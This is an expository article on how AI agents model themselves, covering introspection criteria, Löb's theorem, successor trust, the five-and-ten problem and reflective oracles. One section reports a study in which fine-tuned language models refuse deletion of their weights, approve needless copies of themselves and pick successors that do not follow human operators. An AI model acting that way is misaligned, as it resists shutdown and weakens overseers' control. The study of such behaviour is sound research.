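# Self-modelling AI agents: uncertainty about their own reasoning and the limits of introspection

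## What it means for an agent to model itself and report on itself

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its self-model is whatever it uses to predict or describe its own states, reasoning or behaviour. A self-report is a statement it makes about those things, whether true or false. Companies now give purchasing, programming and research work to agents built on language models, which are programs that write text by predicting it one piece at a time. The people who supervise these agents ask them what they believe and why they acted. The reliability of the answers is a question for logic, the philosophy of mind and psychology as well as computer science.

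An agent that buys parts for a manufacturer might receive offers from three suppliers for the same bracket and order from supplier B. If a manager asks why, the agent might answer, "B could deliver soonest."

### An agent inside the world it predicts

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires three abilities of an agent: it generates actions, it models their outcomes, and it changes its behaviour when the link between action and outcome changes. A thermostat lacks the third. The purchasing agent has it if it stops ordering from a supplier whose deliveries start arriving late. The abilities come in degrees, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a problem for any such definition: an observer can describe every system with inputs and outputs as if it had a goal, so calling one goal-directed requires a further standard. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard is whether the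 description helps explain the system. The purchasing agent meets it, because "it wants cheap brackets on time" predicts its orders fairly well.

Such an agent needs a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves this for agents whose shortfall from the best possible performance is bounded across a sufficiently diverse set of goals. Their policies, the rules by which they choose an action in each situation, encode an accurate predictive model of the environment. The proof covers environments that the agent observes in full, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partial observation and randomness. Both theorems concern the environment, and neither proves that the agent has a model of itself.

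*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for a self-model by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her actions are part of that environment, so to predict it she must also predict herself. The purchasing agent is in Emmy's position. If B offers a discount on a second order next month, the discount has value only if the agent will place that order, so the agent must predict whether it will.

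Emmy is smaller than her environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, and a model that leaves things out may leave out things about Emmy. Knowing too much also causes trouble. If the agent is already certain that it will choose B, the probability that it chooses supplier A is zero, and the usual formula for the chance of a late delivery given A breaks down:

P(late | A) = P(late and A) / P(A) = 0/0

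The agent then cannot use this formula to compare its choice with the alternative. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, makes this problem worse for agents that use proofs to choose.

One response is to let the agent stay uncertain about itself until it acts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes an idealised agent called Self-AIXI, which does not know its own strategy as it picks each move. Self-AIXI combines a model of the environment with a model of its own future actions, whereas other designs search through a tree of future decisions. People arguably plan in a similar way, without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

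Dealing with other agents gives an agent a further reason to model itself. If B's sales agent is forming expectations about the buyer, the buyer can predict the seller only by predicting what the seller expects the buyer to do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) builds a mathematical framework in which an agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so evidence about either bears on the other. If both agents run on the same underlying model, the buyer's own inclination to hold out for a lower price is evidence of what the seller will do.

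### What a language model is made of

The purchasing agent in the example is a language model with access to e-mail and an ordering system. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It does this using its parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers set during training. Along the way it computes other numbers, layer by layer, called activations or hidden states. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations change with the input, so a question about what the model was considering when it chose B is a question about its activations.

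Researchers can extract patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. The difference was a vector, a list of numbers, for "all caps". Adding such a vector to the model's activations during another task pushes the model towards the concept, so researchers call it a steering vector. In concept injection, researchers add the vector and then ask the model what it notices.

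Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, including many human explanations of why somebody bought something. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example dialogues that show the desired kind of answer. In preference optimisation, people, or a model standing in for them, choose between two answers, and training makes the chosen answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. None of these stages requires anyone to check the model's explanations of itself against its activations.

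The later stages of training affect how a model talks about itself. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and could compare versions built on the same pre-trained network. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and Lindsey found that variants trained not to refuse did better. A model's poor performance on such a test may therefore reflect reluctance to take part as well as limited ability.

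Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes the answer, and read it back as input. If the purchasing agent wrote "B delivers in four days, the others in ten" before placing the order, it can later quote the line correctly, but an accurate quote doesn't show that the line caused the order.

### How a self-model changes what a model chooses

A self-model may influence choices even if it is arbitrary. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, changed only what a model's "I" refers to. They fine-tuned five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five self-conceptions, in which the model describes itself as one of the following: its file of weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues state what the self is and when it ends. A separate model screened out anything that expressed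 a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

The researchers then posed scenarios in which a maintainer proposes to end one of these things with no loss of performance. Models that identified with their weights refused to have the weights deleted 45 percentage points more often than the unmodified models did. The equivalent increase was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Refusals fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons where the threatened thing was not the one the model had been trained to identify with, so a general tendency to refuse does not explain the pattern.

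Models that identified with something that can exist in several places at once (their weights, family, goals or preferences) approved a needless copy of their own deployment in 42 to 53 percent of responses, compared with 15 percent for the unmodified models. In another scenario, the model configured its own successor. In 96 percent of cases, the unmodified models chose a successor that follows the human operator, while models that identified with their family, goals or preferences did so in 41 to 46 percent.

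These results come from a single training run per variant and from multiple-choice answers to hypothetical cases, which another language model scored. Hao and Ho measured the choices models stated, not actions they took. Within these limits, the finding matters for self-reports because a model's statements about itself may help produce its later choices, whether or not those statements are accurate.

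### Four routes to the same answer

If the agent's answer to the manager is true, and delivery time did decide the order, the agent could still have arrived at "B could deliver soonest" in several ways. It could have read its own state, if some process in the network registers what influenced the choice and passes that information to the reply. It could have inferred the reason from its behaviour, by noticing that the fastest supplier usually wins its orders. It could have repeated training text, in which buyers very often cite delivery time. Or it could have guessed correctly.

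The manager reads the same sentence in every case. How the agent produced it starts to matter when the true cause is one that nobody expects. Suppose that next month the agent picks B because B is first in the list. A report that came from the agent's state would change accordingly. An inference from past orders would change only once the record showed the pattern, and the stock phrase about delivery would not change at all. A report is grounded if it would have been different had the reported state been different. A confabulation is an explanation that sounds sincere but is false, or true only by accident. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to vary something, such as the order of the list or the agent's activations, and check whether the report changes too.

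### Inner sense, inference and transparency

Philosophers have long disputed how people know their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes two meanings of "privileged access". One is that self-knowledge is especially secure, and the other is that people gain it by a method only they can use. Research on machines mostly concerns an idea related to the second, that a machine has access to facts about itself that an outsider with the same input and record of its behaviour lacks.

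Only some ways of learning about oneself count as introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), the process must at least yield judgements about one's own mind only, and about what is happening in it now or was happening a moment ago. Many philosophers add that it must be direct, detect a state that already exists, or take special effort, but these additions are disputed. Under the time condition, a manager who asks the purchasing agent about its reasoning a week later is asking for a memory or a reconstruction rather than introspection.

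On the inner-sense account, introspection resembles perception. John Locke wrote of an "internal Sense" by which the mind perceives its own operations, and later versions propose a mechanism that scans and represents mental states. In the purchasing agent, such a mechanism would detect the weight the network gave to delivery time. The resemblance to perception is imperfect even in people, since supporters and critics of the account have tended to agree that introspecting has no distinctive feel comparable to the distinctive look of seeing red.

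On the inference account, self-knowledge is much like knowledge of other people. You may infer that you like Thai food from the fact that you keep driving across town for it. An agent that explains its choice from its order log is making the same kind of inference, and a manager with the log could make it too. The psychologist Alison Gopnik supported this view with evidence that children learn to ascribe beliefs, desires and pretence to themselves at about the same age as to others. They recognise their own past false beliefs, for example, no earlier than other people's. But Gopnik, too, allowed for some direct awareness of inner activity, and no prominent author holds that self-knowledge and knowledge of others are exactly alike.

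On the transparency account, a subject answers "do I believe that P?" by looking outward and considering whether P. An agent asked whether it believes that B is reliable examines B's delivery record and reports the verdict as its belief. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) explains the appeal of this method, which needs no special introspective faculty and yet works only in the first person, since my assessment of the evidence reveals little about what you believe. But facts about B are not, on their face, evidence about anyone's mind. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that considering the question may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. The objection is more serious for questions about reasons, because an agent that looks at the offers again will find the best case for B, which may not be what persuaded it an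 hour earlier.

These accounts may be compatible. Some philosophers hold that people know different kinds of mental states by different methods, and the same could be true of a machine.

### What a report has to show

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a stronger kind of introspection, modelled on inner sense.

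| Criterion | Requirement | An answer about supplier B that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Lindsey) | The description of the internal state is correct. | The agent names delivery time, but the order of the list decided. |
| Grounding (Lindsey) | The description depends causally on the state it describes. | The agent would have named delivery time whatever had decided. |
| Internality (Lindsey) | The dependence does not run through text that the model has already written. | The agent reads the reason off its chain of thought. |
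| Metacognitive representation (Lindsey) | The model registers the fact about its state internally, before or while it reports. | A bias towards the word "soonest" surfaces in the reply, and nothing in the network registers the bias. |
| Privileged access (Singh and colleagues) | The report depends on features of the internal state that the input alone does not reveal. | Anyone with the three offers could predict the answer. |
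| Second-order computation (Singh and colleagues) | The report comes from a state that represents another internal state. | A fixed link turns one activation into the words "delivery time". |

A self-report can easily be accurate without being grounded. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it learned the phrase in training, not by inspecting itself. Grounding also doesn't guarantee privileged access. The purchasing agent's answer might depend on its internal state even if an outsider with the same offers could have worked it out. Song and colleagues, whose proposal Singh and colleagues discuss, would require the self-report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

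The case for the metacognitive criterion rests on a thought experiment. Someone stimulates a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The network begins "I am thinking about", and the bias makes the next word "love". The sentence is accurate and grounded, but the network had no recognition of its own state before it produced the last word. Lindsey therefore prefers to ask whether the model notices an unexpected thought, because a correct "yes" seems to require a step beyond the bias itself. He grants that this evidence is indirect and that his experiments do not demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

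For Singh and colleagues, a model introspects only if one of its internal states is about another. It is not enough for an answer to depend on the model's activations, because all its answers do. When a model labels a customer's review as favourable, for example, it uses a hidden state, but both that state and the label are about the review. Singh and colleagues compare ordinary computer programs, which use values in memory, with reflective programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

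Accuracy alone cannot show which kind of process produced a report. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow beyond some size. It might be right nearly every time without monitoring any state as its own, and its reports would match those of a system that did. To tell the two apart, Singh and colleagues want experiments in which the two kinds of process would produce different answers and, ultimately, evidence from inside the network. This standard is demanding, but accuracy and grounding would often be enough for a manager who only wants to know whether the agent's stated reasons are the real ones.

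Three questions remain about the agent that chose B. Can it settle its uncertainty about its own reasoning if every check it runs relies on that same reasoning? What can its reports on its inner states establish if quite different processes produce the same words? How far can anyone trust its account of its motives?

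## Proofs about what a reasoner cannot establish about itself

An agent that doubts its own reasoning might try to remove the doubt by proof. It would write down the rules it reasons by, treat its own program as a mathematical object, and derive what that program will do and whether its conclusions are true. Logicians have known since the 1930s that some of these derivations are impossible for any consistent reasoner. Each impossibility result rests on specific assumptions, so how much it matters for the purchasing agent depends on how many of them the agent meets.

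### Doing the opposite of a prediction

Suppose that suppliers A and B try to predict the agent's orders, and its owner gives it a rule to make this harder. Before each order, the agent must run a forecasting program on its own code and then buy from the supplier that the forecast does not name. Any forecast is therefore wrong, however sophisticated the program. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. Alan Turing used one in 1936 to show that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

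The argument requires the agent to have its own code so that it can give that code to the forecaster. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, makes this possible. A program can reconstruct its own description and use it without storing a complete copy of itself, which would also have to contain a copy of the copy. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) relies on the theorem for its constructions, in which an agent has to verify a proposed modification of itself.

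The forecaster must also answer before the agent acts, and it must name one supplier. If it runs the agent's code to make its forecast, that code runs the forecaster again, and no answer ever arrives. If it hides its forecast from the agent, it can be right every time. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that does the opposite of any prediction it hears, and conclude that a forecaster facing it is either inaccurate or silent. A forecaster that can randomise its answer also escapes the contradiction, and reflective oracles build on that idea.

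So for every forecaster, there is an agent that defeats it. This does not mean that a single agent can defeat every forecaster, because the contrary agent defeats only the program it consults. A second program could predict the order perfectly by running the first one and reversing its answer. The result also does not show that agents generally fail to predict themselves. If an agent always buys the cheapest bracket that will arrive on time, a forecast of its next order does not affect the order and can easily be correct.

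Another problem arises when an agent's behaviour follows a prediction about it. An agent that buys from whichever of two suppliers it expects to buy from will make either prediction come true. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever announces the prediction can then steer the agent by choosing which self-fulfilling prediction to announce.

### Löb's theorem

Just as the diagonal argument limits predictions of behaviour, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits trust in one's own reasoning. It concerns a formal system S, a list of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer can check. S must be strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one such system. Sentences and proofs can be coded as numbers, so a system that can prove statements about numbers can also prove statements about its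 own proofs.

Write □P for "S has a proof of P" and → for "if ... then". The sentences □P and P are different. If P is "B's brackets will arrive on time", it is about brackets, while □P is about the existence of a string of symbols. If S had a false axiom, □P could be true and P false. A reasoner that trusted itself completely would therefore want to establish □P → P for every P, which amounts to saying that S is sound. Löb's theorem limits when it can:

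If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

In other words, S can vouch for its own reliability about P only when it can prove P anyway. The proof uses three facts about provability, known as the derivability conditions:

1. If S proves P, then S proves □P.
2. S proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. S proves □P → □□P.

Condition 1 means that S can recognise its own proofs, condition 2 that it can chain them together, and condition 3 that it can prove that it recognises them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) also requires that S can express self-referential sentences, which mathematicians usually take for granted. For any P, coding sentences as numbers yields a sentence L that S can prove equivalent to □L → P ("if L is provable, then P").

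Now assume that S proves □P → P. The argument runs as follows.

1. By the construction of L, S proves L → (□L → P).
2. By conditions 1 and 2, S proves □L → □(□L → P).
3. By condition 2 again, S proves □L → (□□L → □P).
4. Condition 3 supplies □L → □□L, so S proves □L → □P.
5. Combining this with the assumption □P → P, S proves □L → P.
6. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, S proves L.
7. By condition 1, S proves □L.
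8. From lines 5 and 7, S proves P.

If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that S is consistent. If S proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The logician Raymond Smullyan called reasoners "modest" if they are confident only in particular beliefs for which they have good reasons, and not in their beliefs in general. By Löb's theorem, S must be modest if it is consistent. Modesty is not a sign of error, since Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency either, and almost all mathematicians believe that it is consistent.

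### A machine that acts only on proof

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) applies this to a machine that acts under precise conditions. He adapts most of his cases from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's manuscript of the same year, *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle*. A machine M reasons within S and may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. For example, the action could be paying a deposit to supplier B, and A could be the statement that no sequence of orders under the contract will exceed the budget.

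M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can now establish □A, the statement that A is provable in S. But its licence requires A itself, and Löb's theorem prevents M from using □A → A as a general principle. M therefore has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

The same thing can happen without an assistant. M may find a short proof that A is provable, and a procedure for writing out the proof of A, when that proof is far too long to write. M would then have to trust itself, and it still cannot act on "I can prove A".

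A designer could repair both cases by rewriting the licence to accept a proof of □A as well as a proof of A. Weaver gives two further cases in which this isn't enough. In one, the licence requires a proof of a statement about every month of an open-ended contract. M might prove that S has a proof for each month but be unable to prove the statement for all months together.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a better choice of S could close this gap, but none can. Let A(n) be the sentence "the number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that, for every n, A(n) is provable in S. If n does not code such a proof, S can prove A(n) by a finite check. If n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). A system that could always pass from "each case is provable" to "all cases are true" would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules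 out.

In the other case, M proves "A or □A". M should pay if A is true, and also if A is provable. But M has established neither half separately, so even the rewritten licence does not permit it to pay.

Ignoring every □ when applying the licence would not work. Peano arithmetic proves the sentence "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Removing the references to proof turns this into "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

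### Building a successor

The problem becomes harder when M wants to hand over the decisions themselves. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action will achieve its goal G, and it is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. The first agent can prove that the successor will act only after proving in S that the action achieves G. But to conclude that G will in fact be achieved, the first agent needs the soundness of S, which it cannot prove. Accepting □A in place of A doesn't help, because the agent has to endorse every future judgement of the successor, not just one sentence it can name.

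This obstacle also applies to an agent that rewrites its own code, and even to one that doesn't, since an agent inside its environment has to reason about its future self as another part of that environment. If the purchasing agent followed these rules strictly, it could not justify leaving next month's orders to its future self.

A partial solution is to give each successor a weaker system. Call Peano arithmetic S0. Let S1 be S0 plus the assumption that S0 is sound, let S2 be S1 plus the assumption that S1 is sound, and so on. Löb's theorem does not prevent a stronger system from proving that a weaker one is sound, so an agent that reasons in S10 can trust a successor that reasons in S9. After ten such steps, though, the last agent reasons in S0 and cannot trust a successor that also reasons in S0. Starting with a higher-numbered system only delays this. Each agent can also prove less than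 the one that built it, even though the process is meant to produce more capable agents.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to continue the sequence indefinitely without letting the agents' deductive power fall below a chosen level. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

Dropping the demand for justification creates a different problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent must place an order for brackets, and any day will do. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the order goes out, so it can wait. Each later version reasons the same way, so the order never goes out. An agent that trusts its successors without justification may be free of contradictions and still fail at its task.

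### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about its own choice by proof can also reject an option that is plainly better. In the example Demski and Garrabrant use, an agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It has the source code of its own program and of its small universe, which pays $5 if it takes the five and $10 if it takes the ten. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of this form:

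if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. The agent searches for a proof in which x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise, it takes the ten. One would expect the search to fail, because the ten is worth more.

But in the logic of these proofs, an "if ... then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent takes the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the ten, I get a million". Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". If P has a proof that the agent can find, the agent will find it and take the five. It then gets $5, which makes the first half of P true, and it doesn't take the ten, which makes the second half true. So if P is provable, P is true.

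The agent can carry out this reasoning itself by examining its own program, and so prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. Given enough time to search, it finds the proof and takes the five. The proof contains no mistake, and P is true, but the agent wrongly treats P as information about what would have happened if it had taken the ten. More thinking will not correct this error, and because the agent never takes the ten, it never gets the experience that could correct it.

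The outcome depends partly on how the agent is built. An agent that starts with the shortest proofs and acts on the first one it finds will take the ten in this simple universe, because the correct payoffs have very short proofs. If the universe is harder to predict, the misleading proof may be the shorter one.

Making an agent uncertain about its situation often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% confident it faces the five-and-ten problem can reason the same way within that 95%. Uncertainty about its own hardware can make the problem worse. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines that it is malfunctioning, expects bad consequences and so goes left.

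A more effective remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot foresee. A rule can do this by making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do. The diagonal argument then helps the agent, because it implies that the agent cannot predict its choice with certainty.

An action taken unpredictably may have different effects from the same action taken as a policy. Someone applying for a job as a security guard might get away with one unpredictable theft, but an interviewer who can judge character would never hire a person who steals regularly. An agent that learned about theft only from its random experiments would therefore underestimate the consequences of stealing as a policy.

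The self-fulfilling step that costs this agent $5 can also be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers programs that read each other's code before playing a game in which each can gain by betraying the other. One program searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When it plays against a copy of itself, the statement "we both cooperate" is true if both searches succeed. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that they do, provided the limit is high enough, so both programs cooperate and reach the better outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, a true, self-fulfilling proof leads to the worse outcome because the agent uses it to compare options.

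### Changing the licence or the logic

Weaver responds to the trust problems by accepting Löb's theorem but changing what the machine has to establish. He adds a predicate W(A), which means that A is assertible, or that there is a perfect rational justification for it. He keeps the principle A → W(A), called capture, but omits the converse, W(A) → A, called release, because accepting it would mean endorsing every justification, including those that depend on release itself. For sentences containing W, he also uses intuitionistic logic, which drops the law of excluded middle, the assumption that every sentence is either true or false.

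Both omissions are needed. Weaver's system can prove that the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" is false without producing a contradiction. If the system included release, a contradiction would follow, and if it included the law of excluded middle for such sentences, it would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Adding an axiom that all the main axioms are assertible gives a larger system that can prove all its own theorems are assertible. The proof goes through any derivation line by line, using the facts that the axioms are assertible and that each inference from assertible sentences yields another assertible sentence. The larger system therefore proves □A → W(A) for every A, where □ now refers to proofs in that system.

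Weaver then changes the licence so that whenever A permits an action, W(A) permits it too. This lets M act in all the cases above where it could not. If the assistant has proved A, then W(A) follows. If every month's statement is provable, then each one is assertible, and an axiom for W makes the general statement assertible too. If M has proved "A or □A", then W(A) follows from either half.

This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the system never proves that provable sentences are true. The designers supplied the step from "assertible" to "act on it" when they wrote the licence. Weaver proves that the system will not prove a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible, but his proof has to assume that the original system S is sound, not just consistent. He gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent,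 but the added axiom is false, and the enlarged version of the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every sentence becomes assertible, and the machine has permission for every action on its list. Yet this system also proves that all its theorems are assertible. Such a proof is therefore available whether the axioms are good or bad, so confidence in the axioms has to come from somewhere else.

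Weaver's simplest suggestion for successors is to let them prove theorems but not act, so that the original machine keeps control of every action. If successors have to act, he weakens what each agent must prove before acting. The first agent has to prove only that its action makes "G is achieved" assertible through some number of nested levels (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). Each later agent's number is one lower than its predecessor's, without end, and the extra level allows each agent to endorse the next. No ordinary whole number can begin a sequence that descends forever, so the numbers have no definite values. Any finite part of the sequence is still consistent, and a standard result of logic then makes the whole consistent. Weaver suggests thinking of the first number as unspecified and very large, and he doubts that the problem as it stands has a more ordinary solution.

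Ahrenbach weakens one of the derivability conditions instead. He reads □P as "the agent believes P" and finds that the usual logic of belief satisfies all three conditions. Condition 3 becomes positive introspection, which means that if the agent believes P, it believes that it believes P. The usual logic also assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction. These assumptions are incompatible for an agent that can consider self-referential sentences. The agent believes "if I believe a contradiction, then that contradiction is true", because the first part is false. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

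Ahrenbach's solution is to drop positive introspection for belief, so the agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. He instead requires that the agent believe P only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows P. An alternative version requires only that its knowledge leave this possibility open. He considers this a realistic picture of people, who have incomplete information and reason to be cautious about their own beliefs. The agent's self-model is less complete as a result, because the agent no longer has beliefs about all of its beliefs.

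Dropping positive introspection does not prevent a contradiction about knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the assumptions that whatever an agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem of the logic, and he insists that the agent can consider self-referential sentences. The sentence "I do not know this sentence" then produces a contradiction. If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it. But that is what the sentence states, so the argument has proved the sentence, and the agent must know it because it knows every theorem. Philosophers call this the knower paradox, and it does not depend on positive introspection. Ahrenbach's proof that his logic is safe covers only belief.

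### From formal systems to trained networks

The purchasing agent in the running example does not satisfy the assumptions behind these results, because it is a neural network that computes probabilities and does not derive its conclusions from a consistent list of axioms. It also places orders without waiting for a proof, so the absence of a proof will not stop it. People facing the five-and-ten problem have no difficulty taking the ten. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that theorists lack a satisfactory account of what an agent does when it considers an action it will not take, not to predict that intelligent machines will get stuck when they work out their own actions.

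The theorems do imply that an agent reasoning from consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot use those axioms to prove that everything it will ever prove is true. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this limit on certifying a successor and proposes only approximate trust over a limited period. According to the paper, such constraints limit how far a system can improve itself but don't make self-improvement impossible.

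Agents that reason with probabilities may be able to establish more about themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that, under certain conditions, agents that choose whatever they expect to be best by their own standards would have no reason to rewrite their own future decisions.

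The most informative result holds only under severe conditions. Each act of self-modification can change only one future decision, and the agent must estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent that could estimate this accurately would already have much of the self-trust that the proof is supposed to explain. They suggest building a more realistic theory on logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them.

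These theorems do not show that a network cannot introspect. Löb's theorem assumes a system capable of one kind of self-observation, since by condition 1 it can prove that it has proved something whenever it has done so. Weaver's machine could accurately report which sentences it had proved, but it has difficulty getting from "I have proved this" to "this is true". A manager who asks the purchasing agent why it chose supplier B needs to know whether the agent's report matches the process that produced the order. The theorems do not settle that question, which requires evidence about the particular network.

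## Formal models in which a reasoner holds consistent beliefs about itself

A forecaster that is allowed to use probabilities can be right even about the agent that always does the opposite of its forecast. If the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between naming A and B, the agent buys from each half the time, so the statement "it will buy from B with probability 1/2" is true. Mathematicians have built on this observation to describe reasoners that hold consistent beliefs about their own outputs, probabilities and future decisions.

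### An oracle that may toss a coin

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's question in a single step. The best-known example determines whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop. It doesn't help an agent predict itself, because an agent that consults the oracle is no longer an ordinary program, and the oracle cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

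*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines a device that answers questions about programs that consult the same device. Its motivating example is Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code. If each could predict the other, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would always switch. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither run ever finishes.

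In their model, programs can toss coins as well as consult the oracle, which may itself answer at random. A query consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction p between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. Write P(M = 1) for that probability when M runs with the oracle O. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

if P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty

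if P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty

When P(M = 1) equals p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random with any weighting. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that meets both conditions for all queries at once.

The exemption for exact ties prevents the contrary machine from causing a contradiction. Let M query the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and output the opposite of the result. If the oracle returns 1 on this query with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

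1. Suppose 1 − q is above 1/2. Then the oracle must always answer 1, so q = 1 and M never outputs 1. This contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose 1 − q is below 1/2. Then the oracle must always answer 0, so q = 0 and M always outputs 1, which is again a contradiction.
3. The only remaining value is 1 − q = 1/2. Here the oracle is free to toss a fair coin, and if it does, M outputs 1 exactly half the time.

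The oracle's answer to this query carries no information about M, but its answers to other queries about M do. When asked whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.4, the oracle always answers 1, and at 0.6 it always answers 0. A program can therefore determine the probability to any precision, although nobody can predict a single output. The probability is 1/2 only because that is the threshold in M's query. If M instead queries the oracle about 0.8 and outputs the opposite of the answer, the same three steps show that it must output 1 with probability 0.8.

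Consistency does not always determine a unique answer. Suppose M queries the oracle about itself at p = 1/2 and outputs the answer. M could then output 1 always, never or half the time, and all three satisfy the conditions. Different reflective oracles settle such cases differently. This is the problem of self-fulfilling predictions again. The model handles it by assuming that all agents use the same oracle, so they at least agree on which prediction fulfils itself.

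An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose it values an order from supplier A at 0.6 and one from supplier B at 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program E that outputs 1 with this probability:

(value of B − value of A + 1) / 2 = (0.8 − 0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.6

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 whenever B is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2 and orders from B if the answer is 1. The values may depend on what other agents do, and those agents may be consulting the oracle about this one. This doesn't cause an endless loop, because each agent makes only one query.

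Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the choices of such agents always form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Conversely, for each Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from how the oracle answers when the two options are tied.

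This agent would avoid the five-and-ten problem, in which a proof about the agent's own choice makes the better option look worthless. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a separate program that computes what would happen if each action replaced the agent's actual output, so the agent never has to derive the consequences of an untaken action from facts about its own code. The model does not explain how to obtain such a program, which is the hard part of the problem.

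### A market in mathematical claims

The oracle removes contradictions by adding randomness to the world. A reasoner can also be uncertain about something that involves no randomness. The purchasing agent's code and inputs may fully determine its next order, but the agent doesn't know what the order will be until it has finished computing. This is called logical uncertainty, and the agent can reduce it by thinking more, without any new observations.

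Standard probability theory has no room for uncertainty about the result of a calculation. If one sentence implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, however little time it has had to calculate.

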